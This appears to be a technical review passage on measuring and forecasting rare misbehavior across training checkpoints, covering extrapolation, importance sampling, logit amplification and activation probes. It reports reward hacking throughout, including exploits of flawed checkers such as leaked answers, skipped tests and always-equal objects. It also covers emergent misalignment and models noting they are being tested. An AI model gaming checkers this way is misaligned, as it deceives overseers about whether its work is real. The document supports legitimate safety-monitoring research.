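Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, keeping only those that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 rollouts. They divided these into prompts with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 rollouts and prompts with none. The method separated the two groups as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. Since each mixed token requires running two models, the reduction in computation is probably closer to 15-fold.

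However, this test measures only how well the estimates rank prompts, not whether the estimated rates are right. It was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 wouldn't change the AUROC. The ranking is enough for a developer deciding which prompts to investigate, but a researcher asking whether a checkpoint misbehaves once in ten thousand responses or once in a million needs the rate itself.

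Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test. But the importance sampling used the abliterated variant as its proposal model, without the blending, early switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even. So the result doesn't show which method is better when each is at its best.

### Different routes in the two models

Like importance sampling, extrapolation between models can miss a route to the behavior that the less safe model rarely takes. Suppose a model can refuse a request or comply by one of two routes, with these probabilities:

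| | Original model | Less safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Route B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a single choice decides the route, route A accounts for about 99 percent or more of the compliant answers in every mixture that complies at least 1 percent of the time. Extending a line fitted to those mixtures gives an estimate of about 3 in a million for the original model, but the true rate is about 101 in a million, nearly all by route B. The real curve bends near the original model, where 100 rollouts per step would almost never produce a compliant answer.

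Unlike importance sampling, the fitted line is not correct on average, and more rollouts at the same values of α would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A researcher could repeat the extrapolation with a second less safe model, made in a different way. If the two estimates disagree, at least one of the lines is wrong, but they could agree and still be wrong if both miss the same route to the behavior.

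### What extrapolating over training time would require

Neither Jones and colleagues nor Pernice and Aranguri extrapolated from one stage of training to another, so what follows is an inference from how their methods work and fail.

A researcher could estimate an early checkpoint's rate by using it as the original model and a late, misbehaving checkpoint as the less safe one. The mixtures would connect the two checkpoints without retracing the course of training, and the line would be extended to the early checkpoint. The same formula amplifies the difference between two checkpoints when α is outside the range from 0 to 1. The main danger is that the late checkpoint has learned new ways to misbehave. EleutherAI's early exploits looked accidental and its later ones deliberate, so a line fitted to the later kind might be a poor guide to the rate of the earlier kind.

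Forecasting a later checkpoint's rate from earlier ones is harder, and it requires rates that are measurable early on. Suppose a developer measures a rate at steps 100 and 200, each with a relative error of 30 percent, and extrapolates to step 600. Even if the logarithm of the rate rises in a straight line, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 7. Measuring a rate near 1 in 10,000 that precisely would take about 110,000 responses at each of the two checkpoints.

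An option that needs less compute is to calculate the probabilities of a fixed set of bad responses at every checkpoint, much as Jones and colleagues did with their fixed sentences. This gives a smooth curve even when the probabilities are tiny. But it covers only those responses, and their probabilities may rise because the model is learning to write in their style.

The developer would also need a scale on which the behavior's rate grows linearly during training, and theory doesn't provide one. In a very simple model of reinforcement learning, with a single adjustable logit controlling a rewarded behavior, raising the behavior's rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes about ten times as many steps as raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A line fitted to the logarithms of the early rates would then predict that the behavior becomes common much later than it does. Other training algorithms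 would give other curves, and a change in the data or the reward could change the shape of any of them.

Such a forecast would require testing on complete training runs that were not used to choose the scale, including runs in which the behavior never became common. Jones and colleagues could divide 100,000 prompts into many separate tests. But successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, so 20 of them amount to roughly one test of whether the run's early trend predicted its end.

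## Experiments that estimate or amplify a rare behavior at successive checkpoints

*Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (EleutherAI, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate reward hacking at successive checkpoints and compares the estimates with counts. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on examples of cheating at programming problems. It saved checkpoints at widening intervals, so most fall early in training.

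The problems come from djinn, EleutherAI's library of programming tasks. Each task has a checker with a deliberate flaw and a second, sound checker. A program that passes the flawed checker but fails the sound one counts as an exploit. There are 26 kinds of flaw. Some checkers expose the expected answers to the program they are testing, some skip their tests on request, and some let the program supply its own tests. Each task description includes a hint about the flaw, disguised as, for example, a log or an error message. EleutherAI kept only tasks that another model, DeepSeek V3, could not solve. The main results cover eight kinds of exploit that should require the model to notice the flaw and leave out two that careless code can trigger by chance.

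### Borrowing the opening of the reasoning

EleutherAI takes only the first words of the reasoning from a proposal model and generates the rest with the target model, to keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven. Angell and colleagues use a similar approach.

EleutherAI produces these openings with a method it calls reasoning interpolation. It fine-tunes a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the "donor", on problems followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. It then has the donor solve the problems with reasoning. The donor still cheated in about 34 percent of cases, and its reasoning usually showed an intent to cheat. Because the fine-tuning data contained no reasoning, the donor should still reason in a style that the target is likely to produce.

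The researchers give the target the first 5 to 100 words of the donor's reasoning, let it continue, and run both checkers on the result. They weight each exploit as in ordinary importance sampling, except that the weight is the probability of the opening alone under the target divided by its probability under the donor.

EleutherAI compared the donor's openings with two alternatives at the first checkpoint:

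| Source of the opening | Typical probability of a 5-word opening under the target | Exploits after 5 words | Exploits after 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor made from the same model | 1 in 7 million | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Donor made from Qwen 3 8B | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to write it | 1 in 3 trillion | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Without a borrowed opening, the target cheated in about 0.03 percent of its responses at this checkpoint. Starting the response with five words from the related donor raised that rate about 140-fold, and the target was also far more likely to produce those words than the alternatives. Longer openings led to more exploits but generally gave lower estimates.

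### Estimates against counts

To check the estimates, EleutherAI sampled 64 ordinary responses to each problem at the first five checkpoints below and three at each of the others.

| Checkpoint | Importance sampling | Counting | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 times too low |
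| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

For checkpoints 6 and 25, EleutherAI's published ratios imply errors ten times larger than these, so at least one number in each of those rows must be wrong. Either way, the estimates are within a factor of six only from checkpoint 44 onward, where at least one response in 15 is an exploit and a few hundred ordinary samples would be enough to estimate the rate.

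The first count is only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 1,400. Even the lowest of these rates is 8,000 times the estimate.

The last three estimates exceed 1, so they cannot be valid probabilities. A weight exceeds 1 whenever the target is more likely than the donor to write an opening, and a few such weights can push the average too high. The early estimates also depend on a few samples, which makes them noisy. EleutherAI generated only one to three continuations for each combination of problem, checkpoint and opening length, and one to ten successful exploits typically determined the result. The estimate rose 17,000-fold between checkpoints 1 and 6 and then fell 1,000-fold by checkpoint 15, while the counted rate rose steadily.

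EleutherAI separately examined four of the more complicated kinds of exploit, which did not appear in the counts before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint the estimate was 8.1 in 10,000 and the count was 9.9 in 10,000, but with 64 responses to each of 62 problems, that count amounts to about four exploits. At the next checkpoint the estimate was again five times too low.

### Accidental and deliberate exploits

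To find out what the method was missing, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the counted exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploits searched | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning led to code that happened to pass the flawed checker. The donor's openings steer toward cheating from the first words, so they rarely lead to accidental exploits. This is an example in a real model of the missed-route error described earlier.

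Accidental exploits alone can't explain the size of the error, though. At checkpoint 15, 37.5 percent of the exploits contained such a word. If importance sampling had captured all of those and nothing else, its estimate would have been too low by a factor of less than three, instead of 90,000. The rest of the error probably has to do with when the word appeared, which was typically about three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. Many deliberate exploits therefore also began with ordinary reasoning, which doesn't resemble an opening about cheating.

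The word search is also a crude test of intent, because a model can plan to return a leaked answer without using any of the listed words. Both exploits at checkpoint 1 were of kinds that EleutherAI classes as intentional, so some of the "accidents" may have been deliberate.

If the searched exploits are typical, exploits with such a word rose from about 0.17 to 5.5 percent of responses between checkpoints 15 and 44, a 33-fold increase, while exploits without one rose only fourfold, from about 0.28 to 1.1 percent. A method that detects only deliberate cheating could therefore estimate the early exploit rate very poorly and still detect the kind of exploit that was about to increase most.

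### The trend as a predictor

EleutherAI tested this by asking whether early changes in the estimates predict which kinds of exploit will later exceed a rate of 10 percent. For each kind, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints, against the logarithm of the checkpoint number, and used its slope as the prediction. They included a control model fine-tuned on ordinary programming and mathematics, which never learned to cheat. The AUROC here is the chance that a kind of exploit that emerged had a steeper slope than one that didn't:

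| Signal | Up to checkpoint 5 or 6 | Up to checkpoint 12 or 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, related donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, openings by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The related donor gave perfect predictions by the second cutoff, even though its rate estimates were off by orders of magnitude. Tracking a fixed set of bad responses across checkpoints takes less compute, but the last row is a reason for caution about this method, because the probabilities of those responses predicted no better than chance.

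But the test was easy. It had only 16 cases, covering eight kinds of exploit in each of two models. All six positives came from the model trained on exploits, as did two of the ten negatives. The other eight negatives came from the control model. A detector that could tell the two models apart, but ranked the kinds of exploit within each at random, would score 0.90 on average. The perfect score also required ranking the exploit-trained model's two negatives below its six positives, which would happen by chance one time in 28. EleutherAI draws no firm conclusion from two such cases.

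The target may also have trained on the same kinds of exploit that the test used. EleutherAI writes that the two sets didn't overlap, but elsewhere it says the training data was the 611 problems of the test split, and its epoch counts fit that figure better. If the target did train on those problems, the slopes may partly reflect it learning the donor's training material.

The target also learned by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that these models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts at the task that a weak checker had accepted. The later fine-tuning experiments suggest that a low propensity to cheat was part of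 the difficulty. After training on example exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35 percent of new kinds of exploit when asked to. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20B still cheated in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in under 5 percent.

This difference in training matters because reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, would reward a faulty program that happens to pass, making similar programs more likely. The later behavior could therefore start from the accidental exploits that importance sampling missed. A better test would use reinforcement-learning runs on similar tasks, with some runs ending in hacking and others not. Suitable settings already exist, such as the one in *Steering RL Training*, which compares ways of preventing reward hacking.

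### Amplifying what training has changed

Goodfire's method doesn't need examples of the behavior. It runs an earlier and a later version of a model on the same text, and at each token exaggerates the difference between their logits:

amplified logits = later + α × (later − earlier)

Setting α to 0 gives the later model, and setting it to −1 gives the earlier one. Positive values go beyond the later model in the direction training has moved so far. Sampling from the amplified logits works as usual.

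Suppose that before training, the logit of a refusal's first token exceeds that of a harmful answer's first token by 12, and that the first 5 percent of the run reduces this gap to 11.7. At temperature 1, the model then complies about once in 120,000 responses. Amplification with α = 20 reduces the gap by another 6 (20 × 0.3), to 5.7, and the amplified model complies about once in 300 responses.

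Goodfire used α = 20 on OLMo 2 1B, with the one harmful request described at the start. The request asks for something hurtful to say to parents who are planning a big birthday party. These are the compliance rates during reinforcement learning:

| Point in the run | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 in 50,000 | |
| 5% | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | |
| End | 1 in 100 | |

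A few dozen amplified samples at the 5 percent point would probably have revealed a behavior that 50,000 ordinary samples did not. The behavior was mild. One of the amplified answers that the judge labeled harmful was "Your birthday is meaningless", and some went on to criticize or disown their own earlier statements.

Goodfire chose an α of 20 by trading off the strength of the effect against the coherence of the answers. If logits change at a constant rate throughout a run, the first 5 percent of training produces 5 percent of the total change. Adding 20 times that change to the checkpoint's logits brings the total to 105 percent, so the amplified model should approximate the model at the end of the run. But the amplified model's rate was 1 in 25, four times the final model's 1 in 100.

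Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that models change at a roughly constant rate during RLVR training, where an automatic check determines the reward. They tracked the log probability of each token in fixed reasoning texts, written by the starting model, through training. In all 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a straight line typically explained over 70 percent of the variation. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses a similar regularity in the weights to predict later checkpoints from early ones. A developer could sample from a predicted checkpoint instead of from amplified logits.

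Rare behaviors may not follow this straight-line pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise in the reward, which makes infrequent patterns very hard to learn, so frequent ones dominate. Their test texts came from ordinary sampling and would seldom contain a behavior that occurs once in a million responses. The straight-line pattern was also weaker in supervised fine-tuning, where a line typically explained only about 40 percent of the variation in a weight.

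### Small amounts of bad data

In Goodfire's other main experiment, on emergent misalignment, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice and then asked the unrelated question "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" With 5 percent bad advice in the data, about 1 in 10,000 responses was harmful. Amplifying the difference from the original model with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when there was little bad data. The experiment varied the data instead of comparing checkpoints from one run, but it shows that amplification can reveal the effect of a small amount of bad data.

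The amplified rate can't easily be converted back into an ordinary one. A straight line through the logarithms of the two rates would put the original model's rate at about 4 in 10 trillion, which seems much too low. Goodfire's top-p cutoff may partly explain this, because the rate jumps instead of rising smoothly when amplification lifts a harmful token past the cutoff. The judge's labels were also questionable. One randomly chosen "harmful" answer suggested getting a gun, but another advised trying to befriend the husband before leaving.

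Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the same technique on a much larger model. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than an earlier snapshot from its training or the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, to say that it was being tested. Amplification made such statements more common, and they often came earlier in the response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already recognized most of these scenarios as tests, so this behavior was not rare. The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes opened by offering a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, and takes it as a sign that too much of this training could make a model rude.

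### Turning amplification into an estimate

An amplified rate shows that a checkpoint can be made to produce a behavior, but not how often it does so without amplification. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which uses altered logits to provoke unwanted behavior in automated audits, measured how many ordinary samples were needed to match the score of one altered sample. Across six combinations of model and behavior, the number ranged from 11 to 898. Two combinations with similar gaps between ordinary and altered scores required 63 and 898 samples.

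Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a way to estimate a behavior's ordinary rate from its amplified rates. They studied training that makes insecure code rarer, so they amplified the behavior by moving in the opposite direction, from the later, safer checkpoint back past the earlier one. In their notation, α = −1 is the later checkpoint, α = 0 is the earlier one, and insecure code becomes more common as α rises above 0.

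ALE first generates unlabeled responses at many values of α and measures how far each amplified model has moved from the earlier checkpoint. It uses these distances to pick a value where failures should be common but the curve has not yet begun to flatten, then samples and judges 1,024 responses at that value. Pernice and Aranguri's extrapolation fits a line to failure rates at several values of α, but ALE gets the slope from this single batch. It uses the two checkpoints' token probabilities to calculate how fast each failed response's log probability changes with α, then averages over all the failures to estimate the slope of the log failure rate.

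Suppose 10 percent of responses fail at α = 4, and the log probabilities of the failed responses rise by an average of 1.5 per unit of α. The estimated failure rate is then 0.1 × e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 4,000, for the earlier checkpoint and 0.1 × e⁻⁷·⁵, or about 1 in 18,000, for the later one. The same 1,024 responses also give an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't assume a straight line.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, and 37 of the 41 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. In 29 of the tests, the model wrote a single short expression. The other 12 required whole functions and compared earlier and later checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run. For five pairs of checkpoints, the published results include counts and estimates at both ends, so they show how well each method measures a change during training. The table gives the factor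 by which failures became rarer:

| Security problem | Training steps | Counting | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Later failures also found by amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption setup | 7 to 10 | 33 | 125 | 3,300 | 0% |
| File loading | 6 to 8 | 43 | 73 | 5 | 0% |
| Web tokens | 4 to 6 | 13 | 11 | 3.5 | 61% |
| Key size | 6 to 8 | 80 | 52 | 94 | 94% |
| Search patterns | 8 to 10 | 150 | 92 | 141 | 97% |

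The last column is the share of failing programs counted at the later checkpoint that also appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling measured the change accurately where this share is high. In the two cases where it is zero, the importance sampling estimates were wrong by factors of about 100 and 8, in opposite directions. An estimator's error can therefore change a great deal within two or three training steps, so comparing checkpoints doesn't cancel it. Extrapolation was more stable, and its estimates of the change were off by at most a factor of four.

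The file-loading task shows how this happens. A typical failure loaded the file in a way that could let an attacker run code. But every failure counted at steps 8 and 9 used the safe loader and failed the security test because it didn't catch an error the loader can raise, which doesn't show that the program was unsafe. As in EleutherAI's study, the judge counted two different behaviors as one, and the proposal mostly produced the wrong one. Extrapolation came within 14 percent of the count at step 8, but none of the counted programs appeared among the amplified failures, so its accuracy there was probably partly luck. At step 9, its estimate was eight times too low.

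Retrospective estimation would usually involve checkpoints much more than two or three steps apart, so the extrapolation would be longer and mismatches of this kind would be more likely.

### False alarms

Goodfire's OLMo 2 result would be useful as a warning only if amplification rarely produces behaviors that never emerge later in training. The result can't show how rare that is, because it comes from a single prompt on which the behavior did emerge. On other prompts, an amplified model with α = 20 might comply with many requests that the final model always refuses.

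Even a modest false-alarm rate could make most flags wrong. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts early in a run, and 10 of them will produce harmful responses by the end. If amplification flags all 10 and also 5 percent of the others, it will flag about 60 prompts, and only one flag in six will be correct. The developer couldn't use ordinary sampling to separate the correct flags from the false ones at that stage, because the behavior would still be too rare, and would have to continue the run to find out.

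To measure the false-alarm rate, researchers would need many prompts and several complete runs, including runs in which nothing harmful emerged. They would have to fix α and the alarm threshold in advance, since a large enough α can make almost any model behave strangely. They could also amplify a random change of the same size as a control. Anthropic ran a similar control in a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing some internal signals related to being tested raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to as much as 8 or 9 percent, while equally large changes along ten random directions produced no misaligned actions.

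The ALE results don't settle the matter either. Reichherzer and colleagues left eight targets out of the comparison because direct counting found no failures, so there was no rate to compare with. They also added a rule that the method gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified responses fail, after one pair of checkpoints showed the need for it. Without the rule, extrapolation would have overestimated that pair's two rates by factors of 11 and 71.

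Amplification can also miss a behavior completely, because it only exaggerates changes that training has already made. If a model first finds an exploit halfway through a run, the difference between its first two checkpoints may show no sign of it. *SimHack* (2026) describes models that rarely hack at the start but discover an exploit during reinforcement learning and then adopt it quickly.

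## Internal and elicited signals that appear before the behavior

If a behavior never appears in 1,000 responses, the count gives only an upper limit on its rate. But the model's activations while generating those responses can shift gradually while the rate is still too low to measure. Asking the model about the behavior can also produce an informative answer every time. Several teams have looked for signals like these that rise before the behavior becomes common.

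Detecting a change in an internal or elicited signal takes far fewer samples than detecting a change in the rate of a rare behavior. If a signal's average rises by a fifth of its standard deviation between two checkpoints, the rise is two standard errors with 200 prompts at each checkpoint. Showing that a behavior's rate has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of responses. However, a rise in the signal may not lead to a rise in the behavior.

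Most of the internal signals come from linear probes or concept vectors. A linear probe classifies an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers, using weights fitted to labeled examples. A concept vector is the average activation on examples that show some concept minus the average on examples that don't. If these averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), the concept vector is (4, 0). A new activation's score is how far it extends in that direction, so (4, 7) scores 4 and (2, 7) scores 2. Angell and colleagues' steering vectors come from the same subtraction, but here researchers use the vector to measure activations instead of changing them.

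### A coding model and its flawed tests

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) is the most detailed study of an early signal. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three known flaws. One flaw let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The researchers also ran a complete test suite that didn't affect the reward. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and less than 10 percent on the complete ones.

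They propose that, before hacking becomes common, this training teaches an ability they call PRIME. It has three components: judging whether a solution is correct, recognizing what the checker will accept, and reasoning about gaps in the checker that a program could exploit.

The team measured each component in three ways. Two judge models scored from 0 to 5 the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. They also scored its answers to direct questions about a fixed set of finished solutions, which it saw without test results. The researchers then recorded the activations at the end of each direct question, before the model answered, and scored them with concept vectors.

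The components passed the researchers' threshold in this order:

| Component | Direct questions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | step 27 | step 22 |
| Recognizing the checker | step 47 | step 43 |
| Reasoning about its gaps | step 103 | step 96 |

Sustained hacking, which the team defined as a hack rate of at least 25 percent at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164. The written reasoning was a weaker signal than the direct questions and lacked about a third of the exploit reasoning found by asking directly.

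The earliest of these onsets is less informative than it seems, because the scoring guide for judging correctness asked for a clear assessment with specific reasons but did not require the assessment to be right. At step 40, after this component had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still treated 82 percent of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated only 14 percent as correct and identified 74 percent as wrong. The exploits in EleutherAI's work changed in a similar way, from apparently accidental to deliberate.

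### Forecasts from checkpoints that rarely hack

Beigi and colleagues also combined the three components into one score, the share of the fixed hacks for which the model's answers received at least 4 out of 5 on every component. This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking.

To find out whether the score adds anything to the current hack rate, they sorted 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by both measures. The table gives the hack rate 20 steps later:

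| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15 to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5 percent of the time but scored high went on to reach a hack rate of 37 percent, while those that already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but scored low reached only 25 percent. In every row, a higher score went with more hacking later, so the score seems to add information beyond the current hack rate.

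However, the comparison doesn't hold the training step constant. Both measures rise during training, so among checkpoints with the same hack rate, the high-scoring ones may come later, and the step number might predict part of the difference. The 200 checkpoints also aren't independent tests. The two groups in the main comparison have unusual combinations of score and hack rate, and probably contain the fewest checkpoints.

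"Under 5 percent" is also a broad category for rare behavior, since it includes both 4 percent and one in a million. A few hundred responses would usually reveal a rate of 1 percent, so counting could have given a warning well before sustained hacking began. The experiment shows that the score can help predict when an uncommon behavior will become common, but it is still unknown whether the score rises while the rate is only 1 in 10,000.

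The score is least useful early on. In the runs that ended in hacking, it was about 0.15 more than 60 steps before sustained hacking, but honest models in this setting normally score 0.15 too, so a developer couldn't tell from that score which kind of run it was. The score reached 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking and 0.55 about 20 steps before.

The score also correlated with the rate of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, explaining 77 percent of the variation in that rate between checkpoints. It rose about 45 steps before those answers became more common. But two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

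### Understanding an exploit and using it

The direct questions test whether the model understands an exploit. The model sees a finished solution and must say whether that solution could pass a limited checker while failing the task. An honest human code reviewer would score well on these questions.

Beigi and colleagues separated understanding from use by changing the rewards during training. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40 percent and the score 0.74, they copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. When they used the complete tests to reward one copy, its hack rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but its score stayed at about 0.73. Under the flawed tests, the hack rate was 65 percent at an only slightly higher score.

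The score still indicated a real risk of relapse. When the researchers reintroduced the flawed tests after 80 steps of honest training, the hacking rate returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. But the honestly trained model had a high score even though its propensity to hack was low.

In three other copies, the researchers repaired two of the flaws and left one open. Each copy shifted to the remaining exploit, and its reasoning about that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit increased. These models already knew how to hack, so the result is about which exploit a hacking model will turn to next. It doesn't address whether an honest model will start hacking.

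Differences between models also limit what the score can predict. After the same training, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 0.10 and hacked 8 percent of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.78 and hacked 65 percent of the time. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in this comparison, 0.82, and hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models, at 48 percent. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the behavior without removing the understanding.

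Some evidence suggests that the internal signals help cause the behavior. Removing the three concept directions from the model's activations reduced the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a flawed checker fell only from 61 to 59 percent. But the removal also led to fewer partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests and more ordinary failures, so the directions seem to represent something broader than cheating.

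### Directions taken from a late checkpoint

The activation signal appeared first, but a developer could not have used it at step 22. Beigi and colleagues computed the concept vectors at step 200, when hacking was common, because that checkpoint produced plenty of both high- and low-scoring answers. They then applied the vectors to earlier checkpoints. At step 22, a developer would have had few examples of exploit reasoning from which to build a vector.

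The direct questions don't have this problem, although they require examples of hacks. The activation signal also leads them by only four to seven steps. The team built the vectors to predict the scores of the answers the model was about to give, so the two methods measure nearly the same thing.

Applying a late vector to an early checkpoint is also risky because training can change how a network represents a concept. Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that probes fitted at one point in training fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further steps. Dingeto then ran both versions of the network on the same inputs and fitted a simple mathematical map from one set of activations to the other. This restored the probes in all nine cases without new labels, showing that the information was still there. Without such a correction, a low early score could mean either that the concept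 is absent or that the early model represents it in a different direction.

Sometimes even fitting a new probe doesn't fully restore the score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probe scores during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the run. With a new probe fitted at each checkpoint, the score still fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

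Researchers can avoid relying on a late checkpoint by computing the direction before training starts. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, derived a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to code. They then trained two small models in a setting where the models could rewrite their own tests. The directions computed before and after training were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Scores along the direction rose as hacking rose, but Wu and Tang don't report that the scores rose first.

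In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted activation directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from OLMo-3 7B after only 0.22 percent of its pretraining. Adding these vectors to the finished model's activations made it show the traits more strongly, although the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. A rough direction can be good enough for steering because it still points partly toward the trait. It may be much worse for detecting a faint signal, since most of what it measures could be unrelated to the trait.

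Probes for capabilities can stay accurate for longer as training continues. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), probes trained on early pretraining checkpoints of Apertus-8B predicted task performance at later ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77. This may not hold for probes that predict whether a model will cheat on a problem, which is different from whether it can solve it.

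### Small amounts of bad data

The internal feature mentioned earlier, which responds to small amounts of bad data, comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder that describes each activation as a combination of a few active features from a set of about 2.1 million. They looked for features that became more active when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice, then boosted 1,000 candidates, one at a time, to see which made the original model misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which is usually active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

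The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. The feature became clearly more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad, for both insecure code and bad health advice. Misalignment didn't show up in the evaluations until 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

Each mixture was a separate, completed fine-tuning run, so the signal is early only in the sense that it appears at a lower proportion of bad data. Within a single run, the feature might rise at the same time as misalignment or after it. The researchers also identified the feature from models that were already misaligned. In one test, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment evaluation, and the toxic persona feature still ranked in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize its importance among the other 99.

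A model could also score zero on misalignment and still misbehave occasionally. In a related experiment in the same paper, a score of 0.1 percent came from a single response, which suggests about 1,000 responses per evaluation. If the mixtures were tested the same way, a score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent. In Goodfire's experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, training on 5 percent bad medical advice led to about one harmful response in 10,000, a rate that a sample of 1,000 would miss 90 percent of the time. The feature may therefore have appeared alongside a slight tendency to misbehave instead of before it.

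Exploratory tests on two small Llama models found a similar gap. When 5 percent of the data was bad medical advice, activations had already shifted 28 percent as far from a cleanly trained model's as they did when all of it was bad. Even with improved test questions, judge models found little misalignment until half the data was bad. But this shift, often called activation drift, isn't necessarily a sign of misalignment, because harmless fine-tuning also changes activations.

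### Monitoring seven traits

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tests whether a monitor can distinguish harmful from harmless drift. Before fine-tuning, the researchers compute an activation direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is the difference between the model's average activations under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts and record how far the average activation has moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs then predicts the misalignment rate from these seven numbers.

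Across 468 checkpoints of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the monitor missed 1.8 percent of those above its alarm level of 6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the rest. When it used seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, instead of the chosen traits, it missed 37 percent, and with random directions it missed 44 percent.

The alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the crossing, not before it. But all five false alarms came in runs that later crossed 6 percent, and none came in the 12 runs that never did, so in this test the false alarms served as early warnings.

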